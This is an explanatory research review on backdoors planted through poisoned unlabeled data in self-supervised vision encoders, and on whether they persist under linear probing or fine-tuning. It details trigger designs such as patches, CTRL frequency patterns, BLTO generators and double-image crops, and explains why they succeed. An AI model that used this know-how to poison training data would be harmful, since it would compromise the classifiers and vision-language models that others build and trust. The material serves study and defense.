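# Do Backdoors Planted in Self-Supervised Pretraining Survive Linear Probing and Fine-Tuning?

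## What is a backdoor planted in unlabeled pretraining data?

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called its features. People who need an image classifier usually start with an encoder that someone else has already trained on a very large set of images, then train a classifier on top of it for their own task, such as reading traffic signs. The first stage, called pretraining, often needs no labels. In self-supervised learning, the training task comes from the images themselves. For example, the encoder might learn to recognize that two crops come from the same photo.

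A backdoor is a fault that an attacker deliberately plants in an image classifier. The classifier behaves normally unless an image contains a particular mark, called the trigger. It assigns images with the trigger to a target class that the attacker chose in advance. The trigger can be a small colored square or a pattern too faint for people to notice. An attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels, by adding altered images to the unlabeled data used to train the encoder.

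Nobody is likely to spot poisoned images in unlabeled pretraining data. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) say they are sure nobody inspected the billion public Instagram images used to train the model SEER. Checking images by hand takes about as much work as labeling them, and avoiding that work was a large part of the reason for self-supervised learning. The risk also extends beyond classifiers, because the same kind of encoder supplies the vision component of large vision-language models (*BackdoorIDS*, 2026).

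### From a web photo to a wrong answer

Saha and colleagues tested their attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of the ImageNet photo collection. One of their target classes was the Rottweiler. Here is what happens to one dog photo in their pipeline.

The attacker pastes a colored patch, 50 by 50 pixels, at a random spot on a Rottweiler photo and posts the photo online, where a data-collection script picks it up. In the experiment, the attacker altered about 650 photos, half of all the Rottweiler photos, which gives a poisoning rate (the share of pretraining images the attacker altered) of 0.5%. The victim then pretrains an encoder on all the collected images. Because the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns to give patched images Rottweiler-like features.

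Next, somebody trains a classifier on the encoder's features, using clean, correctly labeled photos. Saha and colleagues used 1% or 10% of the labeled set for this and excluded the poisoned photos. The classifier does well on ordinary test images, but when the attacker pastes the same patch onto a picture of a laptop, the classifier labels it "Rottweiler".

Every label in this example was correct, and the person who trained the classifier could check every downstream image and find nothing wrong.

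The experiment is easier for the attacker than the open web would be, though. It used ImageNet-100, rather than newly scraped images, for both pretraining and the downstream task, so the target class was certain to exist in both. A real attacker has to guess that someone will build a classifier with a "Rottweiler" class. Using one dataset for both stages is common in the literature. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (2024) likewise discarded the labels of a standard dataset, pretrained on the images, and then trained a linear classifier on the resulting features.

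### How an encoder learns without labels

Most of the attacks target contrastive learning and its close relatives, which train an encoder to give similar features to two altered views of one image. SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, is the plainest example. It takes a batch of N images and makes two views of each by random cropping, color distortion and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N views into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, maps those features to the vectors that enter the loss. For two views i and j of the same image the loss is

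loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two vectors, the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when the two views of one image become more alike and when views of different images become less alike. After pretraining, practitioners discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

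Five pretraining methods come up again and again in work on these backdoors. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe the first four in *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking*:

- SimCLR compares each view with all the others in the same large batch.
- MoCo v2 compares it with a running queue of earlier images, whose vectors come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder.
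- BYOL has no dissimilar pairs. One network learns to predict the output of a second network, whose weights are a moving average of the first one's.
- SimSiam also does without dissimilar pairs, and it blocks the training signal on one of its two branches.
- Masked autoencoders hide most of an image, typically 75% of its patches, and learn to reconstruct the missing pixels. He, Chen and colleagues (2021), who proposed the method in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, discard the reconstructing part (the decoder) after pretraining.

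The masked autoencoder is the odd one out, because nothing in its training pulls two views of an image together.

### Which weights change downstream

The encoder, with weights θ, maps an image x to features f(x). A linear classifier computes one score per class, W·f(x) + b, and picks the class with the highest score.

Linear probing, also called linear evaluation, freezes the encoder weights θ and trains only W and b. For a ResNet-50 encoder, which produces 2,048 features, and a task with 100 classes, W and b together contain 204,900 parameters, while the encoder's more than 20 million weights stay fixed. Full fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained θ but updates θ, W and b together on the labeled downstream images.

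Some experiments don't exactly match either linear probing or fine-tuning. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) puts a small network with two hidden layers on top of the features instead of a linear classifier. The encoder is still frozen, as in linear probing, and that is what matters for whether a backdoor survives.

The label budget is the number or share of labeled downstream images available for adaptation, and it is a separate choice from the adaptation method. One can train a linear classifier on 1% of the labels or fine-tune the whole network on the same 1%, as Chen and colleagues did with SimCLR.

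Even without an attacker, linear probing and full fine-tuning can lead to quite different conclusions about the same encoder. When He and colleagues increased the decoder's depth from one block to eight during pretraining, accuracy rose from 65.5% to 73.5% under linear probing but barely changed after full fine-tuning, from 84.8% to 84.9%. Backdoors may not behave the same way, but it would be risky to infer the fine-tuning result from the linear-probing result.

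### Two attackers

A data-poisoning attacker, like the one in the Rottweiler story, can add or alter some pretraining images but has no control over the training. *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) assumes that this attacker knows only that the victim uses self-supervised learning. Dai and colleagues consider backdoors harder to plant in self-supervised learning than in supervised learning because the attacker has no labels to falsify and no access to the loss function. The attacker does usually need to know which images show the target class, to put the trigger on them.

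An encoder-releasing attacker trains an encoder or modifies its weights, then publishes it. Jia and colleagues consider both a dishonest provider and a third party who downloads a clean encoder, inserts a backdoor and republishes it on a site such as GitHub. Their attack further trains a clean, already trained encoder. One part of the loss moves the features of triggered images toward those of a picture from the target class, and the rest keeps the features of that picture and of ordinary images close to what the clean encoder produces. The attacker needs a supply of unlabeled images and, by default, a single picture of the target class, but never sees the victim's labeled data.

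*The Platonic Defense* (2026) divides earlier attacks in the same way, listing the work of Saha and colleagues as an attack on the data and BadEncoder as an attack on the weights. Users who download encoders only from a trusted provider are fairly safe from an attacker who alters the weights, but even an honest provider may have scraped poisoned images.

Results for an attacker who controls the encoder's weights are weak evidence about one who can only poison the training data, and vice versa. An attacker with the weights can measure the backdoor, strengthen it and try again until it works. This attacker can also prepare for the victim's fine-tuning. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) optimizes its trigger against a set of models that the attacker has fine-tuned as stand-ins for the victim's. A data-poisoning attacker has to work through a training run that someone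 else designs, and Dai and colleagues found an attack that works well with SimCLR but fails completely with MoCo v2. So even if a backdoor survives fine-tuning when the attacker tampers with the encoder directly, that doesn't prove that poisoned data could produce an equally persistent one.

The inference is also weak in the other direction. Jia and colleagues add their backdoor in a later round of training, after the encoder has learned its features. A backdoor that formed together with those features during pretraining may be stored differently in the weights, and fine-tuning may affect it differently.

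### Counting successes

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test images that a classifier gets right. The attacker needs it to stay high, since a drop would raise suspicion. (Jia and colleagues reserve this name for a classifier built on a clean encoder. They call the same measurement on a backdoored encoder "backdoored accuracy", which is easy to misread as a score on triggered images. *GhostEncoder* (2023) follows the same usage.)

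The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test images that the classifier assigns to the target class when every image carries the trigger. Saha and colleagues instead report a false-positive count, the number of triggered images from other classes that the classifier assigns to the target class. Their test set has 5,000 images, 50 per class, so the count can't exceed 4,950.

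Jin and colleagues add a stricter measure, the flip rate. It is the share of test images from outside the target class that the classifier assigns to the target class only when the trigger is present.

A hypothetical test set shows how much these measures can differ. It has 1,000 photos, 100 from each of ten classes, and the target class is "dog". Without the trigger, a classifier built on the backdoored encoder mislabels 45 of the 900 other photos as "dog", and a second classifier, built on a clean encoder, makes the same number of these errors. The trigger is then added to every photo.

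| With the trigger on every photo | Poisoned encoder | Clean encoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real dogs called "dog" | 90 | 80 |
| Other photos called "dog" both before and after | 40 | 40 |
| Other photos newly called "dog" | 185 | 20 |
| ASR | 31.5% | 14.0% |
| False-positive count | 225 | 60 |
| Flip rate | 20.6% | 2.2% |

The ASR of 31.5% comes from 315 photos, but 90 of them are of dogs, and the classifier mistook another 40 for dogs even without the trigger. The trigger changed the classifier's answer on the other 185.

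Not even all of those 185 are due to the attack. The clean encoder was not trained on the trigger, yet 20 photos still switch to "dog", perhaps because the patch covers the part of the picture that identified the object. Saha and colleagues' experiments show the same effect. On one of their clean encoders, trained with BYOL, pasting on the patch lowered average accuracy from 60.0% to 53.2%. When the target class was "gas mask", false positives rose from 32 to 70.

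The right baseline is therefore a clean encoder shown the same trigger. If we compared triggered with untriggered images only on the poisoned encoder, we would attribute to the poison damage that any patch causes. Jia and colleagues report this baseline as ASR-B. In the table it is 14.0%, so the backdoor accounts for the remaining 17.5 percentage points.

The baseline is near 10% on a balanced task with ten classes, as Dai and colleagues note for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, but it can be much higher. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, Jia and colleagues measured 37.5% with one clean encoder and 46.1% with another, because their target, the digit one, is the most common class. The problem is worse on tasks with two classes. Jin and colleagues reran an older attack, Latent Backdoor, on a medical dataset labeled "tumor" or "no tumor", with "no tumor" as the target. The flip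 rate was only 1.9%, but the ASR was 57.0%, high enough to suggest a working backdoor.

### Why freezing the encoder matters

Linear probing cannot remove a backdoor from the encoder, because it leaves θ unchanged, so a triggered image has exactly the same features after downstream training as before it. The attack can still fail, because the new classifier may use those features differently.

Full fine-tuning removes that guarantee because it can change every weight, including the ones that respond to the trigger. The clean downstream data contain no triggered images, so nothing in the training directly penalizes the backdoor. If the backdoor disappears, it is a side effect of learning the downstream task.

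Claims about how often this happens go beyond what has been measured. Kuniyilh and Machacy (2026) write in their review, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, that a backdoor in the features can persist across fine-tuning strategies, but they report no experiment of their own. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network only for masked autoencoders, because that method did poorly under linear probing with 1% of the labels. The attack was much weaker there, but they could not tell whether the pretraining method or the fine-tuning was responsible, and they left the question to future work.

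Separating the two requires adapting the same poisoned encoder by both linear probing and full fine-tuning, and doing the same with a clean encoder for comparison. The retained effect is the ASR above baseline after full fine-tuning, divided by the ASR above baseline under linear probing. If the ASR is 90% with the encoder frozen and 30% after fine-tuning, and the baseline is 10% for both, the retained effect is 20/80, or 0.25. Each method needs its own baseline because fine-tuning also changes the ordinary errors of a clean model. If the frozen encoder shows an effect of only a few points, the ratio is mostly noise.

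## Why does a classifier trained on clean labels inherit the trigger?

During pretraining, the poisoned data cause the encoder to map triggered images into the target class's region of the feature space. With the encoder frozen, a linear classifier divides that space into one region per class and gives the target label to every image in the target's region, including the triggered ones. Kuniyilh and Machacy describe the effect of the poisoning as a change in the geometry of the features as well as in the final decision boundary.

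Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to detect the colored patch because this is an easy way to match two views of the same photo. The patch looks almost the same in both views, while the dog may appear as an ear in one and a paw in the other. Since the patch appears with Rottweilers in the poisoned data, the encoder would then learn to associate the two.

Some of their results fit this account. When they ran the attack on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the five most common wrong labels for patched images were Doberman, Staffordshire bull terrier, schipperke, Entlebucher and Rottweiler. The patch had moved images into the part of the feature space that contains dogs, so the classifier labeled them as various breeds. Restricting the patch to one class also matters. Patching 5% of the training images, chosen at random from all classes, lowered accuracy on patched test images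 by about five points. The targeted attack lowered accuracy about as much with a tenth as many poisoned images.

Saha and colleagues also tried two older pretraining methods that don't match views. Jigsaw trains an encoder to put the shuffled pieces of an image in order, and RotNet trains one to predict how far an image has been rotated. Average false positives rose only from 47 to 58 with Jigsaw and from 49 to 63 with RotNet, compared with 23 to 461 for MoCo v2. This suggests that matching views creates the backdoor, but the evidence is weak. Classifiers on the Jigsaw and RotNet encoders got only about 20% of clean images right, so those encoders may have learned too little for any attack to work.

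### A worked example

Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, give a simple model of a triggered image. Their attack, CTRL, is for a data-poisoning attacker, and its trigger is a faint repeating pattern across the whole picture, which they create by strengthening particular frequencies in the color channels. They assume that adding a trigger r to an image x mixes the features of the two:

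f(x with r) = (1 − a)·f(x) + a·f(r)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the features that comes from the trigger.

In an invented example, an encoder produces three features. Rottweilers, the target class, have the features (1, 0, 0), laptops have (0, 1, 0), and the third feature is unrelated to either. A linear classifier trained on clean photos learns to use the first feature as the Rottweiler score and the second as the laptop score. The attacker then adds the trigger to a laptop photo, with a = 0.6.

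| Features of the trigger after pretraining | Features of the triggered laptop | Rottweiler score | Laptop score | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0, 1): clean encoder | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | 0 | 0.4 | Laptop |
| (1, 0, 0): trigger fully at the target | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | Rottweiler |
| (0.6, 0, 0.8): trigger partly moved | (0.36, 0.4, 0.48) | 0.36 | 0.4 | Laptop |

The classifier is the same in all three rows and never saw the trigger in training. Only the encoder differs.

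In the last row the attack narrowly fails, but the attacker can make it succeed with a stronger trigger at test time. At a = 0.7, the Rottweiler score is 0.42 and the laptop score is 0.30. By default, Li and colleagues also use a stronger trigger at test time, twice as strong as in the poisoned images. In one experiment on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, they kept the poisoned images the same and made the test-time trigger five times stronger, which raised the ASR from 36% to 99%.

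The images in a real class don't all map to a single point, but a similar argument applies if the encoder groups each class tightly. Contrastive methods usually scale their vectors to length one, so the vectors lie on a sphere. Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* that a tightly grouped class then occupies a cap of the sphere, and a flat boundary can separate the cap from everything else. A linear classifier trained on clean photos finds this boundary easily, and it gives any triggered images inside the cap the same label as the real Rottweilers.

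### How pretraining moves the trigger toward the target

The position of the trigger's features was an assumption in the example. Li and colleagues' derivation gives a reason why pretraining would put them near the target class.

Let x be a photo from the target class, with the trigger r added. A prime marks the second view, so x′ is the photo and r′ the trigger as they appear there. Training increases the similarity between the two views of the poisoned photo. Under the mixing assumption, this similarity is

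(1 − a)²·f(x)·f(x′) + a²·f(r)·f(r′) + a(1 − a)·[f(x)·f(r′) + f(r)·f(x′)]

The first term compares the dog with itself in another view, and the second does the same for the trigger. The third compares the dog with the trigger. It grows as their features become more alike, so the encoder can reduce its loss by moving the trigger's features toward those of the target class. The factor a(1 − a) is largest when the photo and the trigger contribute equally, and it shrinks toward zero if the trigger is very faint or so strong that the photo contributes little.

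Li and colleagues turn this into a lower bound on the similarity between a target-class photo and a triggered photo of something else. Besides the mixing formula, they need two assumptions:

- Alignment: two views of the same image have a similarity of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. The trigger looks the same to the encoder in every view, so f(r)·f(r′) = 1.
- Uniformity: features spread evenly over a sphere with many dimensions, so the features of two unrelated images are nearly at right angles and their similarity is close to zero.

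The proof starts from the two views of the poisoned photo, whose similarity must be at least 1 − ε. The first two terms can contribute at most (1 − a)² + a², so the third must supply at least 2a(1 − a) − ε. Dividing by 2a(1 − a) gives

f(x)·f(r) ≥ 1 − ε / (2a(1 − a))

Now put the trigger on a laptop photo and compare the result with the Rottweiler photo x. By uniformity, the laptop itself adds about zero to the similarity. The trigger adds a·f(r)·f(x), so the expected similarity is at least

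a − ε / (2(1 − a))

With ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.04 at a = 0.1 and 0.40 at a = 0.5. It peaks at about 0.55 near a = 0.78 and falls to −0.05 at a = 0.95, where it is uninformative.

This result is weaker than it looks because its proof comes close to assuming that the trigger and the target already coincide. The proof requires the mixed features to have a similarity near 1 across views, but a weighted average of two vectors of length one has length close to one only if the two point in nearly the same direction. If the encoder rescales the mixture to length one, the two views of a poisoned photo can match perfectly while f(x) and f(r) remain at right angles. Also, a lower bound that falls at high a does not prove that the similarity itself falls. Li and colleagues say that the mixing formula holds only approximately. The derivation shows where a pull toward the target could come from, but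 whether the trigger ends up there has to be measured.

The assumption that the trigger looks the same in every view can also fail. When Li and colleagues fixed a patch in the lower right corner of each image, where random cropping often removes it, the attack did no better than chance. CTRL's pattern covers the whole image, so it survives cropping but not blurring. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Backdoor Contrastive Learning via Bi-level Trigger Optimization* that adding Gaussian blur to the victim's training augmentations cut CTRL's ASR on ImageNet-100 from 35.6% to 1.0%.

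A trigger can also fail because it looks too much like an augmentation. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) reports that three invisible triggers that work well in supervised learning, including an image filter, were less effective on self-supervised encoders. It attributes this to the similarity between the features of triggered images and those of ordinary augmented images. The experiment used the BadEncoder method, so the limits of data poisoning don't explain the result.

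### Measuring the overlap

Saha and colleagues plotted the features of 50 patched images in two dimensions. The patched images were close to the target class on the poisoned encoder but scattered on a clean one. Such plots can distort distances, so Li and colleagues counted neighbors in the full feature space instead.

The entanglement ratio is the share of triggered images' nearest neighbors that belong to the target class. The experiment took 800 clean images from each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and made ten augmented views of each image, for 80,000 reference views. It then added the trigger to 1,000 other images and found the 100 nearest reference views for each one. If the trigger had no connection to any class, the ratio would be about 10%.

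Li and colleagues repeated the measurement with increasingly strong triggers, using the same strength in the poisoned images and at test time. The ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then gradually fell back to 0. The ASR also rose to 100% and fell to 0, but it started falling later. They argue that this delay occurs because triggered images can drift some distance from the target class before they cross the classifier's boundary. With a supervised backdoor, the ASR instead reached about 100% and stayed there as the trigger got stronger.

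In a follow-up, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) argue that a trigger can be too strong to work. In their account, the dog in a poisoned photo connects it to other Rottweilers, and the trigger connects it to the other poisoned photos. If the trigger is too weak, training does little to connect the poisoned photos through it. If it is too strong, it overwhelms the dog's features, and the poisoned photos form a separate group with no link to Rottweilers. In support, they estimated how much information about the original image remains in the features after the trigger is added. That amount fell steadily as the trigger got stronger, and the attack worked best at intermediate strengths, where some of that information remained.

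This also explains why the attacker can safely use a much stronger trigger at test time. By then pretraining is over and a moderate trigger has already acquired features close to the target's, so the dog is no longer needed.

A supervised backdoor doesn't need the dog, because the label connects the trigger directly to the target class. The follow-up compares the two kinds of attack by counting how many neighbors of clean target-class images carry the trigger. With MoCo on CIFAR-100, about 31% did, roughly the same share as came from the target class. In supervised attacks, poisoned images were about as common among the neighbors as images from any unrelated class. The supervised network gives poisoned images and clean target-class images the same label but keeps them apart in the feature space.

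Li and colleagues also checked where in the encoder the effect arises. They cut a SimCLR encoder off at four depths and trained a classifier on the output at each. From the shallowest cut to the deepest, the attack success rate rose from 15.2% to 54.2%, 82.3% and 86.4%, while clean accuracy rose from 64.5% to 83.1%. The response to the trigger therefore builds up through the same layers as the ability to recognize ordinary classes. This is one reason to expect that retraining those layers could disturb it.

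### Does the trigger have to appear in both views?

A simpler explanation of the attack is that random cropping sometimes produces one view with the patch and another with only the dog. Training then pulls these two views together, which would teach the encoder directly that the patch means "dog". Sun and colleagues mention this when they explain how such attacks work.

Saha and colleagues tested the idea with MoCo v2. For each poisoned photo, they made one view from the patched version and the other from the clean version, so the patch could never appear in both. In another run, they also added poisoned photos from random classes in which both views could contain the patch, so the encoder could learn what the patch looks like without linking it to a particular class.

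| Pretraining data | Average false positives on patched images |
| --- | --- |
| Clean | 22.8 |
| Target class patched, both views | 461.1 |
| Target class patched, one view only | 52.0 |
| Target class patched, one view only, plus random images patched in both views | 46.8 |

With the clean baseline subtracted, the one-view version kept only about 7% of the attack's effect, so matching a patched view with an unpatched one can't be the main reason this attack works. The last row makes it unlikely that the one-view attack failed only because the encoder never learned to detect the patch.

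A likely reason for the failure is that both views still show the same dog. The encoder can match them by recognizing the dog, and it does this better if it ignores the patch, which is the main difference between them.

Matching across views can still plant a backdoor if the attack is designed around it, as Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025) showed in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*. They put the patch on an unrelated picture, such as a panda, and paste that picture next to a target-class photo to make one double-width image. When the two random crops land on different halves, one view shows a patched panda and the other a Rottweiler. Only one view contains the dog, so the encoder can only match them by giving the patched panda Rottweiler-like features. With MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, the attack reached an ASR of 84.8%, compared with 50.9% for Saha and colleagues'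 attack in the same tests. The attack depends on how the images are cropped. When Chen and colleagues made every crop cover at least 80% of the image, the ASR dropped from 82.3% to 0.5%, although clean accuracy also fell, from 66.1% to 42.9%.

Their analysis also explains some failures of simpler attacks. They split the features of a triggered image into a part that points toward the target class and a remainder at right angles to it. In the laptop example, the remainder is the 0.4 that still indicates "laptop". Poisoning only target-class photos can increase the first part, but it doesn't train the encoder to suppress the remainder, because those photos contain nothing that conflicts with the target. Patched panda images do train the encoder to suppress it. An attacker who releases the encoder can train for this directly, as BadEncoder does.

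### Why uniformity may weaken a fixed trigger

So far the argument has been about pulling views together. Contrastive learning also pushes different images apart, and Wang and Isola show how the two effects combine. Let M be the number of other images that the loss compares each image with. As M grows, the loss minus log M approaches

−(1/τ)·E[f(x)·f(x′)] + E[log E[exp(f(x)·f(y)/τ)]]

Here x and x′ are two views of the same image, y is a randomly chosen image, E stands for an average and τ is the constant from the SimCLR loss. The first term is lowest under perfect alignment, when the two views have identical features. The second is lowest under perfect uniformity, when features cover the sphere evenly. An encoder trained on a finite set of images can't achieve both, because perfect alignment puts all views of each image at a single point, which leaves gaps between the points.

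In SimCLR, the formula describes the projection head's outputs, not the features that the downstream classifier uses. Their geometry may differ somewhat, which is another reason to give the neighbor counts more weight than the theory.

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier attacks exploit alignment but overlook uniformity. Two poisoned Rottweiler photos are different images, so training pushes them apart even though they carry the same trigger. In Li and colleagues' model, the similarity between poisoned photos x and y is

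(1 − a)²·f(x)·f(y) + a²·f(r)·f(r) + a(1 − a)·[f(x)·f(r) + f(r)·f(y)]

Uniformity pushes this whole sum down, including the last term, the link between trigger and target class, which alignment pushes up. The encoder can lower the sum by weakening this link or by giving the trigger less weight, and either change hurts the attacker. If each image had its own version of the trigger, the middle term would be smaller, and so would the uniformity penalty.

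Sun and colleagues therefore use a neural network, the generator, to produce a different faint pattern for each image. Their method, BLTO, alternates between training a stand-in for the victim's encoder on poisoned data and adjusting the generator so that the stand-in maps triggered images close to the target class. The attacker needs no control over the victim's training. Sun and colleagues then tracked poisoned images during SimCLR pretraining on CIFAR-10. Compared with a fixed patch and with CTRL, the views of each BLTO image matched better and the images stayed more tightly clustered, as expected from the uniformity argument.

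But the comparison doesn't isolate uniformity, because BLTO's triggers differ from fixed ones in other ways. In particular, the generator learns to make images resemble the target class. Chen and colleagues found that BLTO's triggered images reach an ASR of 80–90% even without backdoor training. In their figures, this happens mainly on CIFAR-10, the dataset Sun and colleagues used to track the clustering. Much of that clustering may therefore come from the images' resemblance to the target class.

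Comparisons of pretraining methods are also inconclusive about whether uniformity weakens fixed triggers. BYOL has no dissimilar pairs, so a fixed trigger might do better there. Saha and colleagues' patch did, averaging 1,442 false positives with BYOL and 461 with MoCo v2. But CTRL did worse, with an attack success rate on CIFAR-10 of 61.9% for BYOL and 85.3% for SimCLR. Methods without dissimilar pairs still have to keep features from collapsing to a single point, and Sun and colleagues count SimSiam's mechanism for this as a form of uniformity. Uniformity plausibly weakens fixed triggers, but none of these experiments varies uniformity alone, so the size of the effect is unknown.

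## How often do the attacks succeed when the encoder stays frozen?

With the encoder frozen, published success rates for poisoned pretraining data range from almost zero to 99.8%. Some of that range comes from better triggers, but much of it comes from how the experiments were set up. One attack on CIFAR-10 succeeded 85% of the time in its inventors' tests and 32% of the time in another group's.

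### One patch attack, ten target classes

Saha and colleagues ran their patch attack ten times on ImageNet-100, each time with a different target class and patch, at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. They pretrained small ResNet-18 encoders, then trained a linear classifier on 1% of the labels, about 13 images per class. They attacked MoCo v2, BYOL, and MSF, a relative of BYOL that also pulls each image toward the nearest neighbors of its other view. The table converts their false-positive counts into shares of the 4,950 test images outside the target class.

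| Pretraining method | Average false positives, clean encoder | Average false positives, poisoned encoder | Share of 4,950 images | Weakest target | Strongest target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoCo v2 | 22.8 | 461.1 | 9.3% | Pickup truck, 1.9% | Tabby cat, 29.9% |
| BYOL | 15.4 | 1,442.3 | 29.1% | Vacuum cleaner, 5.8% | Gas mask, 74.4% |
| MSF | 13.0 | 830.2 | 16.8% | Rottweiler, 0.3% | Ambulance, 50.9% |

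The backdoor clearly exists, since clean encoders shown the same patches stay below 0.5% on average. It is also unreliable. On the average BYOL encoder, the patch fails on about seven images out of ten. (All three averages were higher with 10% of the labels.)

Results vary so much between targets that single runs could support very different conclusions. With BYOL and "gas mask", the attack succeeds on three images in four. With "vacuum cleaner", it produces 289 false positives, compared with 126 on the clean encoder. With MSF and "Rottweiler", it produces 14, one fewer than on the clean encoder. But accuracy on patched images in that last case is still only 38.8%, compared with 53.9% on the clean encoder, so the patch is pushing images into wrong classes other than the target, which a success rate for one target class doesn't measure.

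Each run changed both the target and the patch, so these results can't show which matters more. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* reports a comparison with the trigger and the poisoning rate held fixed. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, the ASR was 53.5% for one target class and 75.0% for another. This compares only two classes, but it suggests that the choice of target alone can matter a good deal.

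### CTRL, BLTO and two sets of tests

In 2022, Li and colleagues compared CTRL, their faint frequency-pattern attack, with the patch attack. In 2024, Sun and colleagues reran both alongside BLTO, which generates a different pattern for each image. Both groups used a poisoning rate of 1%, so their results can be compared. All figures are attack success rates.

| Dataset | Pretraining | Patch, 2022 | Patch, 2024 | CTRL, 2022 | CTRL, 2024 | BLTO, 2024 |
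| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 33.2% | 20.8% | 85.3% | 32.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 46.2% | 17.0% | 61.9% | 23.9% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | SimSiam | 53.1% | 12.9% | 74.9% | 34.8% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 4.2% | 33.6% | 68.8% | 53.5% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 6.3% | 41.6% | 42.3% | 85.7% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimSiam | 4.9% | 10.2% | 83.9% | 65.0% | 86.2% |
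| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 10.2% | 6.2% | 20.4% | 46.6% | 96.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | BYOL | 7.6% | 13.9% | 37.9% | 43.2% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimSiam | 5.5% | 13.1% | 39.2% | 35.6% | 98.6% |

Clean encoders scored 10 to 12% on CIFAR-10 and below 2% on the other two datasets. Some of the CIFAR-10 results for the patch are therefore barely above chance.

BLTO has the highest rate in every row. Its ImageNet-100 results are better evidence that the poisoning itself works than its CIFAR-10 results, because on CIFAR-10 its triggered images often fool classifiers even without backdoor training. BLTO also doesn't depend much on the victim's choice of network. Sun and colleagues optimized the trigger on one kind of network and then attacked victims who used others. On CIFAR-10, the ASR stayed between 87% and 93% across eight convolutional networks. On ImageNet-100, it was 82.7% for a small vision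 transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. CTRL was more sensitive to the choice of network. On CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, its ASR was 85.3% with a ResNet-18 but only 38.3% with ShuffleNet-V2, a network designed to use little computation.

Both groups kept the encoder frozen, but neither used a linear classifier. Li and colleagues trained a two-layer classifier on 50 labeled images per class. Sun and colleagues used a nearest-neighbor classifier by default, which labels an image by finding the most similar images in the whole clean training set.

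For the earlier setup, Li and colleagues write that they drew their 50 labeled images per class from the test set and then measured accuracy on the full test set. ImageNet-100 has only 50 test images per class, so if the description is right, they trained the classifier on every image they later used to test it. This should affect clean accuracy more than ASR, because the classifier had seen those images only without the trigger.

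### Why do the two sets of tests disagree?

CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR drops from 85.3% in Li and colleagues' tests to 32.2% in Sun and colleagues' tests. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to how the victim trains the encoder. Their encoders reach about 90% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with about 80% for Li and colleagues, and they point out that a real victim would prefer the better encoder. The difference alone doesn't establish that CTRL works mainly on badly trained encoders.

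The rest of the table doesn't fit that conclusion. The 2024 encoders are more accurate on all three datasets (with SimCLR, 61% against 48% on CIFAR-100 and 71% against 42% on ImageNet-100), yet CTRL did better against them in three of the nine rows. With BYOL on CIFAR-100, CTRL's ASR doubled and the patch attack's rose from 6.3% to 41.6%. Li and colleagues also trained a SimCLR encoder for longer, which raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 80.5% to 83.9%, and CTRL's ASR stayed above 75%. The ASR could still collapse somewhere between 84% and 90% accuracy, but this result gives no sign of that.

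The constant τ in the SimCLR loss is another candidate. Li and colleagues set it to 0.5, while Sun and colleagues give 0.2 for one of their CIFAR-10 experiments. The later group also tried four values against BLTO:

| τ | Clean accuracy | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 90.4% | 10.2% |
| 0.2 | 90.0% | 12.2% |
| 0.5 | 90.1% | 26.8% |
| 0.8 | 90.1% | 81.9% |

If these numbers are right, two encoders can be equally accurate while an attack works on one and fails on the other. The direction of the effect fits the uniformity argument, because a low τ makes the loss push the most similar images apart hardest, and photos that share a trigger are similar. But this test is weak evidence, because none of its four settings reproduces the 91.3% that BLTO scored in the main comparison.

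BYOL and SimSiam also have no τ in their losses, and CTRL did worse with both on CIFAR-10 too, so τ can't be the whole explanation.

Gaussian blur doesn't explain the gap either, because both groups left it out of their main tests. But SimCLR normally includes blur, which nearly wipes out CTRL on ImageNet-100, so CTRL's main ImageNet-100 results are for a victim who has dropped a standard step. BLTO's ASR was 99.1% with blur and 98.6% without it.

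Chance may account for more of the disagreement than either group suggests. Li and colleagues compared three rules for choosing which target-class images to poison, and the ASR ranged from 53.9% to 83.9% with SimSiam on CIFAR-100. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so at a poisoning rate of 1% every rule should select all 500. If the poisoned images came from the training set, the three attacks were identical and the 30-point range is variation between runs. They also report two values, 36% and 67.3%, for what looks like one setting of CTRL on CIFAR-10 with the weaker test-time trigger.

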